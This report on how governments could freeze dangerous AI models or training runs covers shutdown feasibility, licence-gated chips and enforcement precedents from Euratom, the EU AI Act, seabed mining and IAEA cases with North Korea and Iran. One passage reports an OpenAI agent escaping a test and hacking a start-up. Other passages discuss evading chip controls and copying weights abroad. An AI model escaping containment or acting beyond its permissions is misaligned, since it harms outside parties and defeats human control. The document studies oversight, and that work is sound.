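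| A model used only inside a company | The developer | Yes, perhaps without outsiders noticing |
| Weights copied abroad | Whoever runs the computers there, subject to local law | Yes, while any copy survives |
| Open weights | Nobody | A complete stop is impossible |

To suspend a model like Fable 5, the developer only has to stop answering requests. Cloud providers can do the same for customers who use the model through them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable 5, and Anthropic had to restore access on their platforms separately. Because the weights stay where they are, the developer can restore access as soon as the government allows it, which limits the damage from a mistaken order.

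A large training run is harder to stop cleanly, but it is also hard to hide. Miotti notes that the biggest data centres draw as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. If the developer refuses an order, the police can turn to the cloud provider that rents out the chips. Having the power supplier cut the electricity is cruder, because it would also cut off everyone else in the building, and backup generators may keep the chips running for a while. The developer would also lose little work, because it has saved copies. If the invented company in X saves its work every six hours, it loses at most six hours of a 100-day run.

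A model that a company uses only internally has no customers who would notice if it were shut off or turned back on, but it can still do harm outside the company. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from a test and hacked a technology start-up. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that two members of Congress responded with a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. An order like Lutnick's would not have helped much, because it left the company's American staff free to keep using the model. To check that an internal model is really off, a regulator would need people inside the company or some way to monitor its chips.

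Once somebody has copied the weights abroad, the developer cannot switch off that copy. A model of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, would fit on a single portable drive and could cross a border in under 14 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Export controls depend on physical chokepoints, as R Street Institute argues, and a file has none once it has left the developer's premises. Police in the second country would first have to find the copy, which could be in many more places than a training run could, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

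Once a model's weights are public, even a very cooperative group of governments could only make it inconvenient to use. The website that hosts the files can delete them, and large cloud providers can refuse to run the model, but neither step affects someone who has already saved a copy and owns the necessary chips. American export rules also make an exception for software that is already widely available, and a developer that had published its weights would have a better claim to this exception than Anthropic did.

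If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later would have come too late. To be able to freeze every dangerous model, a body would therefore have to control publication as well as training. It would have to decide before release, when nobody outside the developer has used the model much and there is likely to be little evidence of danger.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

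In every case so far, a freeze depends on someone who is willing to obey the order or able to enforce it. Some researchers instead want to build chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. They call this offline licensing because the chip does not need a permanent connection to the authority that issues the licences.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs more slowly until its operator obtains another licence.

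A digital signature prevents the operator from forging the password. The regulator writes a short message that identifies the chip, states how many operations are allowed and includes a serial number, then signs it with a key it keeps secret. Each chip holds a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. If the signature is valid and the serial number is new, the chip starts working and counts down the operations.

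*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which sets out a minimal version of the idea, lists three security features a chip would need. It must run only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has approved, or the operator could remove the check. It must block any return to firmware from before the check existed. It also needs protected memory that survives a power cut, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.

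If each licence covered one week of work at full speed, or about 2.4 × 10^20 operations per chip, the company in X could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a week on its 10,000 chips. After four weeks, the run would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the treaty's threshold of 10^25. If the regulator then withheld the fifth set of licences, the run would stop without anybody entering the building, even if X's government supported the company.

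That would remove the largest obstacle to an international freeze, the need for X's police. It might also avoid the Lotus rule, because an official abroad who declines to issue a licence sends nothing into X. X would probably still regard it as coercion, unless it had accepted the arrangement in a treaty or when its companies bought the chips.

However, counting operations does not show what they are for. The same 10,000 chips could use just as many FLOP answering customers' questions for four weeks, so the regulator would need to know which work was training before it could apply a threshold fairly. It also could not do anything about chips already in use that lack the mechanism, unless their owners installed new firmware.

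The technology is not ready. The 2024 design included an optimistic estimate that a firmware update could let some existing chips support licensing within a year, if they had the three security features. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, concluded that licensing enforced by the hardware still needed research and development, as did remote disablement, hardware off-switches and the counting of operations on the chip. Licensing in the ordinary sense, where companies report their computing to a regulator, is already possible. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) also treats most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that engineers cannot yet build. It suggests slowing chips down by degrees, so that a regulator has options between full speed and shutdown.

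Security is a large part of the difficulty, because a chip's owner has physical possession of it and unlimited time to tamper with it. The 2024 design accepts this risk for its firmware version, on the grounds that attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles offer some protection against a large training run, which needs thousands of chips working together, but less against a copied model that runs on a few. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version with thousands of separate security blocks inside each chip. Manufacturers would have to design these blocks into new generations of chips, and any worldwide scheme would have to wait for those chips to replace the old ones.

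The more serious objection is political, because whoever holds the secret key can stop the computers of every company and country that depends on the chips. A government could use it to cripple a rival's economy in a trade dispute. A thief who stole the key could issue licences to anyone, and an attacker who destroyed it could stop the chips as their last licences ran out. The Fable 5 order gives some idea of how a key holder might behave. The decision was made in private, without a published standard, and one official could change the list of approved users whenever he liked. That order affected two models from one company, but withholding a chip licence could shut down everything that runs on the chip, including hospital software and scientific research unrelated to the suspected breach.

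*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how governments or international bodies could use licences as a pause button, with laws or treaties requiring manufacturers to build in the mechanism. Giving an international body the key would not by itself settle who controls the key, because the body's staff and computers must be in some country. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* raises the possibility of requiring several parties to jointly authorise chip use, so that no single government could keep the chips running alone.

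Sharing the key protects less well against wrongful shutdowns, because the chips stop by default. If three out of five governments must sign each renewal, any three can halt the chips by refusing. If all five must sign, any one can halt them, so an unrelated dispute could shut down the world's data centres. Requiring only one signature would prevent this, but then a company with a single friendly government could never be stopped. Key holders would have to agree in advance on the grounds for refusing a renewal and on what happens if they deadlock. An AI treaty would have to settle the same questions even without special chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared cryptographic control "speculative", its least mature category, and gives remote disablement the same rating for political feasibility.

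## International bodies that already give orders to companies

Interpol can't act without a willing government, but in at least three fields states have given an international body direct legal power over companies. The 1957 Euratom treaty lets the European Commission put a nuclear firm under outside administration or take away its uranium. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission seek the withdrawal of an AI model from the European market. The International Seabed Authority can order a mining company to stop work on the ocean floor.

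### Euratom and the uranium from Lingen

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is legally separate from the EU but has the same members and the same executive, the European Commission. The Commission's inspectors check that companies use uranium and plutonium only for the purposes they have declared. Kilb (2015) writes in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* that the Commission's powers in this field are comparable only to those it has in competition law, and go well beyond those of a classic international organisation such as the IAEA. Kilb is a Euratom official and has an interest in saying so, but the treaty supports the claim.

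Article 83 of the treaty lists four sanctions that the Commission may impose on a company, in order of severity. It can issue a warning. It can withdraw special benefits such as financial or technical assistance. It can put an outside person or board in charge of the company for up to four months, but it must choose them jointly with the state that has jurisdiction over the company. Finally, it can take away some or all of the company's nuclear material. That last sanction is very close to a freeze, because a fuel factory cannot make anything without uranium.

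The Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company of about 200 employees that made reactor fuel in Lingen, in north-western Germany. On 8 May, workers moved a pallet with two containers to take out a box of uranium pellets. Somebody then left the pallet outside by mistake, near the factory's empty containers. The pallet still held three boxes of enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kilograms in total.

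Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with 72 empty containers. He noticed the labels warning of radioactive material, assumed from the pallet's position that they were out of date, and replaced them with labels marked "empty". An ordinary haulage company drove the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane took it to Seattle. Nobody in Lingen noticed it was missing, but on 15 May staff at the parent company in Richland, Washington State, found it during a routine radiation check. The German company reported the accident to the Commission the next day.

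Euratom rules require companies to announce exports of nuclear material in advance and to record every change in their stock. The company had done neither. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) accepted that the breaches were unintentional and noted that the factory's yearly stocktaking had found a discrepancy of only about 0.1 per cent. But it considered the negligence too serious for a warning, because the uranium could have been enriched further to levels of strategic value, and it placed the company under administration for the full four months.

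The administrators could enter every office, read every document and give "any instructions whatsoever to the management or staff". But their task was only to check the company's internal rules on nuclear safeguards, change them if necessary and make sure that people followed them. The factory kept working. Germany agreed in a letter dated 15 August, as the European Commission (1990) recorded when it appointed the administrators, and they started on 21 August.

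By then the German authorities had dealt with much of the problem. On 29 May, 13 days after the company reported to the Commission, officials from the environment ministry of Lower Saxony, the state where Lingen lies, visited the factory and ordered stricter security. The company complied immediately. The Commission took 77 days to reach its decision and another 20 to get administrators into the building, even though the company admitted all the facts.

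The company appealed on 6 October. Euratom appeals do not normally suspend a decision, but an appeal against an Article 83 sanction does, unless the judges order immediate enforcement. The Commission asked for such an order in November, and the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators were due to leave. During the 62 days between the appeal and the order, about half of the administrators' term, the company could have argued that they had no authority over it. Instead, it told the Court that they could stay until the end of their term, and the judges gave this as one of their reasons for granting the order.

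The Court gave its final judgment, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administrators' term had ended. By then, the Court could decide whether the sanction had been lawful but could not spare the company from it. According to Kilb, the Court's case law has helped confirm the Commission's powers.

At Lingen, an international body gave orders inside a private company, but the case was about as easy as such a case could be. The company reported itself, its parent had found the uranium, the local ministry was already at work, Germany helped to choose the administrators, and nobody refused to cooperate. If the company had locked its gates, the administrators would have needed German officials to open them. The treaty provides for forced execution of decisions that require a company to hand over nuclear material,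 but it leaves that to national authorities too.

In a later case with a milder outcome, the Commission warned the company that ran Sellafield, the nuclear reprocessing site in north-west England, about its accounting for nuclear material. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) required the company to repair its accounting by one deadline and prove by a later one that the repairs had worked, or face further legal action. It did not find that any material had gone missing. The company challenged the warning in court. The Commission repealed it on 3 August 2009, as the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010) records. Many breaches of an AI treaty would probably be similar cases of developers keeping poor records of their computing, and a warning with two deadlines would be a better response to them than a freeze.

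Two limits on Euratom's powers would matter a great deal for AI. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission can only call on the member state to punish a company for infringements that Article 83 does not cover. Under Article 84, inspectors cannot check material that a state is processing for defence or has stored in a military establishment. France, which has nuclear weapons, could accept Euratom partly because the inspectors would not check its warheads.

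### From a request for documents to a recall

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission similar authority over general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the invented treaty.

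A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The company in X knows its own plans, so if it wanted to sell its model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission at least two weeks before its run reached the threshold. An inspector who arrived early would then not have to work out what the company intended.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can go through four steps.

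1. Documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask the company for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is obeying the Act. The request has to set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. Evaluation. If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation with a formal alert.
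3. Measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
4. Fines. Under Article 101, a company that refuses information, access or a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

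Withdrawing a product means the company stops supplying it. A recall also aims to get the product back from customers or disable it where they already use it. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, withdrawal and recall have the same effect. For open weights, a full recall is not feasible.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", even though these are harsher measures. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately in any case, and a company that lost its whole European market would surely argue that the Commission should have tried something milder first.

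Such a dispute may end without a withdrawal. The AI Office can begin a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. No comparable legal procedure could make Anthropic's promises to the US government over Fable 5 enforceable.

Under Article 93 the Commission makes a request, and it has nobody it could send to switch off a model, so it relies on the fine to make the company obey. How well that works depends on the company. One with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million. If the company in X is new and has no turnover, its maximum fine is €15 million. That is less than a third of the €48 million its run would cost (10,000 chips for 2,400 hours, or 24 million chip-hours, at an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour). A company that expected to earn billions from its model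 might accept the fine as a business expense. It would still have trouble selling openly in Europe, because business customers and cloud providers have their own reasons to avoid a company in open conflict with the Commission.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including those under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, only on 2 August 2026. It therefore could not have used them when the US Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June. By early December it had held them for four months. At Lingen the Commission took eleven weeks to reach a decision even though the company disputed none of the facts, and a large AI developer would probably dispute most of the facts in its own case.

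The powers also fall well short of a general freeze. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, wherever they trained them. It does not require a licence for training, and none of the measures in Article 93 is an order to halt a training run. A developer outside Europe that received a withdrawal request could leave the EU market and keep selling elsewhere. One that never sold its model in Europe would have no obligations to the Commission, even if the model was extremely dangerous. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so X could avoid it by giving its run to the army, as it could under the Council of Europe's convention.

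### Emergency orders on the ocean floor

The International Seabed Authority has a power closer to a true stop order. Under Article 162(2)(w) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its Council of 36 member states can issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend or adjust operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. These orders apply to mining in "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, where companies hope to collect lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese.

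An emergency order takes effect faster than the Authority's other sanctions. Before the Authority can fine a contractor or end its contract, it must give the company a reasonable opportunity to go to court, normally to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. The convention exempts emergency orders from this requirement, since they might come too late to prevent harm if they had to wait for an appeal. The Authority's rules for exploration also allow its secretary-general to impose temporary measures for up to 90 days while the Council decides what to do.

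States could accept this because they gave up very little. No state owns the Area or governed it before the Authority did, and the convention calls it the common heritage of mankind. A company may mine there only if it has a contract from the Authority and a member state to sponsor it, so an order to suspend work takes back a permission that the Authority itself gave. The sponsoring state must use its own laws to make sure the company follows the rules, and every party must enforce the Chamber's decisions as it would a judgment of its own highest court.

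The power has had little practical use so far because the Authority's contracts have been for exploration, which disturbs much less of the seabed than mining would. The power is also weak because the United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. Under that law, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, can license American companies to mine in international waters.

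The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, already held exploration rights from the Authority through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. It had grown impatient because the Authority's members had spent years negotiating the rules for commercial mining without finishing them. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for seabed mining. Five days later the company's US subsidiary applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific.

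The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that nobody may mine the Area outside the convention. In July 2025 the Council asked its legal and technical experts to look into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The American process still went ahead. In January 2026 the US agency changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company applied again under the new rules.

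The Authority can act against contracts it granted. But a company that mines under an American permit alone has no contract with it, so an emergency order would have nothing to suspend. That leaves states to apply pressure. The convention forbids its parties to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules, so they could turn away the minerals or the ships carrying them.

One powerful country outside the treaty was enough to offer companies a way around the international licence for seabed mining, even though the seabed should have suited such a licence. The minerals lie in known positions, the ships that collect them are easy to see, and no company had income from commercial mining to give up.

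### What a similar power over AI would need

Euratom, the Commission's AI Office and the Seabed Authority each control something that companies want. Euratom's control is the strongest. Its treaty makes the Community the formal owner of all enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use in its member states, although companies have an unlimited right to use what they have properly acquired. If the Commission withdraws the material, it is taking back Community property. The AI Office controls access to a rich market, and the Seabed Authority controls contracts for areas of seabed that belong to no one.

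An AI treaty could require a licence for large training runs, but a company with chips and electricity could still train a model without one. A fuel factory, by contrast, cannot operate without uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. States could copy Euratom's ownership rule by having companies lease these chips while a treaty body or the supplier keeps legal title. Withdrawing a licence would then also end the company's right to hold the chips, but someone would still have to collect them from the data centre.

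A company could also do what The Metals Company did and look for a government outside the treaty. In one respect this would be easier with AI, because a company can rent chips in another country and send its saved weights there, while nobody can move a mineral deposit. But only a few countries have enough chips and power for the largest training runs, so the treaty would need all of those countries, including the United States, rather than every country in the world.

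Courts would be easier to provide. In all three systems the company itself can challenge a decision before international judges, without having to persuade its government to act. A treaty on AI could create a similar tribunal or give the work to an existing one. The hard choice is whether an order should apply during an appeal. Suppose X's company receives a stop order on day 29 and appeals the same day. If the appeal suspended the order for 62 days, the same period for which the sanction lapsed in the Lingen case, the company would be on day 91 of a 100-day run before the order had any force. A freeze would therefore have to take effect immediately, with the hearing afterwards, as under the seabed rule. Mistakes would then be costly for the company, so the tribunal should work fast and be able to award compensation.

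Getting national authorities to carry out the orders is much harder. Even the European Commission depends on national courts and bailiffs to collect a fine if a company will not pay. EU members usually cooperate because they have many other ties, including a shared market and budget, and a government that ignored one judgment would find it harder to rely on the next.

Even those ties are not always enough. In May 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining coal immediately at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint that the mine was draining local groundwater. Poland refused, saying that the power station next door needed the coal. The Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, and the Commission eventually deducted nearly €70 million from Poland's EU funds. The mine kept operating until the two governments settled the dispute in February 2022.

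Turów is probably a better guide to a contested AI freeze than Lingen. A powerful court gave a clear order about a large, visible site in a member state, and mining continued anyway. The Commission could recover the penalty because it was already paying Poland far larger sums from the EU budget. A new AI agency would have no such budget, and X might value its best AI model much more than Poland valued one coal mine.

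A group of states could use the AI Act's method without waiting for a worldwide treaty. They could ban sales in their markets of any model whose developer had no licence for the training run, and give a joint body the power to suspend that licence. Developers based anywhere would have a strong reason to obey if they wanted customers in those markets. The method would be least effective against a model that its developer never meant to sell, including one that a government was training for its own use.

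## How the IAEA inspects, and what happens when a state refuses

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Støre held up as a model for AI, is a weaker version of an earlier proposal. On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear energy to a new UN commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous enough to threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The authority would run any plant that made bomb material, so it could close one without having to order anyone else to do it. States that cheated would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape punishment.

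The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan. The United States offered to give up its weapons only once the controls were working, and until then it would be the only country that had them. Moscow wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It also refused to surrender its veto or to let an international authority run factories on Soviet soil. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

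When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it less power than Baruch had proposed, though parts of his plan survive on paper. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the agency may acquire its own plants and store its members' nuclear material, and the Statute defines "staff" to include guards. The drafters expected many states to get uranium through the agency, which could take it back from a state that misused it. States mostly bought from each other instead. The agency became an inspectorate, but its penalties are still those of a supplier, such as taking back material it provided.

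### What a state agrees to

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made inspection a general duty. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to build nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

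Each party concludes its own safeguards agreement, following the model text in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state must first declare all its nuclear material, except ore still being mined or processed, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also gives the IAEA design information for its nuclear plants. For a new plant, it must do so before any nuclear material arrives, and inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description.

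After that, the work resembles a bank audit. The state divides its plants into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals the staff measure what is physically there and compare it with the books:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 1,050 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but the staff find only 247 kg. The missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, it may have been stolen, or it may never have existed, because every measurement has some error. If the plant can measure the incoming plutonium only to within 1 per cent, the error could reach 10 kg, which is more than a bomb needs. The agency therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount missing, and a small discrepancy in a large plant proves very little.

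Seals and cameras help to fill this gap. A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. As long as the seal is intact and the cameras have recorded nothing suspicious, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of what is inside. They call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure everything again, which is possible only if they can find the contents.

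Inspectors give a week's notice of most routine visits, and 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.) Inspectors can make some visits without notice. However, the state may reject any individual inspector and send its own officials along, and on routine visits the inspectors see only the plant's records and agreed points in the plant.

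The model agreement limits how much the agency may inspect, allowing up to 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. For a plant handling plutonium, the annual limit is generally 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the number of kilograms the plant holds or processes in a year. Quadrupling the plutonium therefore only doubles the limit, from 600 inspector-days at 400 kg to 1,200 at 1,600 kg.

If the agency suspects that a state is hiding something, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has never declared. But the state must agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the dispute can go to the agency's Board of Governors or to three arbitrators. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act before the arbitrators decide.

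Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff. They may check a shipment of nuclear material before it leaves the country, but they may not delay it. The administrators the European Commission sent to Lingen had more authority over one fuel factory than IAEA inspectors have over any plant. A state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, and it does not need the agency's approval for the military activity itself.

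### How much material, and how quickly

Under the model agreement, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time. The agency fixed the amounts and deadlines separately. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline for detecting a diversion depends on how much work the material would still need before it could be used in a bomb.

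| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These quantities are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Even the shortest deadline would be slow for AI. If inspectors checked the invented company in X once a month, they would arrive on day 30 of its run, one day after it had passed the treaty's threshold.

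The bigger weakness is that accounting works only for material the inspectors know about. A state can enrich undeclared uranium in an undeclared plant while accurately accounting for everything it has declared. Iraq did much the same in the 1980s, and the agency learned how far Iraq had got only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. Part of the secret work took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no right to enter.

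In response, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a nuclear site where they are already carrying out another inspection. They can also swab surfaces for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves, which are extremely hard to clean away. The state may protect commercial and military secrets, but it must give the inspectors some other way to answer their question.

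More than 140 states have the protocol in force. It is voluntary, however, and neither North Korea nor Iran is among them.

### What the Board can do about a breach

The Board has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of security treaties with AI in mind. On most questions a simple majority decides and nobody has a veto. The Board has these powers:

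- It can call on a state to do something "essential and urgent" for verification, such as opening a building.
- It can make a finding of non-compliance and call on the state to put things right at once. It must then report the breach to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
- It can also report a state merely because the agency can't verify that all the material is still in peaceful use. The inspectors don't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.
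- If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied.
- It can recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's rights as a member, which takes a two-thirds majority.

None of this closes a facility, because the Board addresses the government and has no authority over the people who run the plant. The Board can ask for its equipment back but cannot collect it. A state that makes its own fuel and wants no technical help has little to lose until the matter reaches the Security Council, where the five permanent members have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement depends on individual governments, above all the great powers.

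### North Korea's eight-year freeze

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated once, from damaged fuel at Yongbyon, its nuclear centre. The inspectors' laboratories found traces in samples of several separations over a period of years, so North Korea could have had much more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like hidden waste stores. Testing the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

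On 9 February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which any party may do with three months' notice. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

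In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of what it had done in earlier years. In June the Board cut off technical assistance. Three days later North Korea resigned from the agency, though it remained a party to the NPT, and the IAEA had no stronger penalty left.

The reactor stayed off because of a deal with the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor, plutonium plant, fuel factory and the construction of two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium promised to build two power stations of a type less suited to making bomb material, and to deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the closed buildings with seals and cameras.

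North Korea's plutonium freeze is probably the best precedent for an internationally monitored freeze on AI training. For eight years Yongbyon produced no plutonium, although the existing reactor could make roughly enough for one bomb a year. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which would have made far more. Inspectors could confirm this continuously because they were on site. But the IAEA had not ordered the freeze and could not prolong it. The deal even postponed the IAEA's special inspection until the first power station was well advanced, and the inspectors never saw the waste.

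The freeze also covered only the sites it listed. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme elsewhere, and the consortium stopped its oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on the 31st. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993.

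The monitoring worked until the end, so the whole world knew almost immediately that the freeze was over, but this made little difference. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea had tested a bomb. By then North Korea had almost certainly extracted plutonium from the 8,000 rods that inspectors had guarded for eight years.

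### An order that Iran ignored

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities. Inspectors confirmed many undeclared activities. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. In February 2006 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour.

That July the Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, and in December it added sanctions. The order was legally an international freeze, binding on Iran as a UN member. Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2006 it had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, and by 2015 it had about 19,000.

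The sanctions hurt Iran enough to make it negotiate. In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China), it agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. In exchange, the other side lifted sanctions. Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol provisionally. The deal set deadlines for resolving disputes over access, the problem that had defeated the agency in North Korea. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven days to settle the matter, and Iran then had three days to comply. A decision needed only five of the commission's eight votes, so Iran could not block one even with the support of Russia and China.

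The deal also included an inventive way to punish violations, which diplomats called snapback. Any of the six powers could complain to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The veto, normally a way to block sanctions, thus allowed a single permanent member to restore them, and Iran's friends could not stop it.

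The deal's procedures could not stop its strongest member, the United States, from withdrawing in 2018, when President Trump reimposed American sanctions. Iran at first kept to the deal's limits, as Wasil and colleagues note, and then gradually abandoned them. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

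### The finding, the strikes and the sanctions of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had again failed to comply, because since 2019 it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions. The Statute requires a report to the Security Council after such a finding, but the resolution "defers the timing and content" of that report, according to a statement published by the UK government (2025). The delay was meant to leave room for diplomacy.

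Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, 13 June. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the campaign ended on 24 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had told the agency about one more enrichment plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the day the bombing began. The agency knows that this plant is at Isfahan, but not exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

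The bombing also ended the inspections, which had put inspectors in Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the agency's report of 13 November 2026, reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The model text supports him, since it keeps an agreement in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT.

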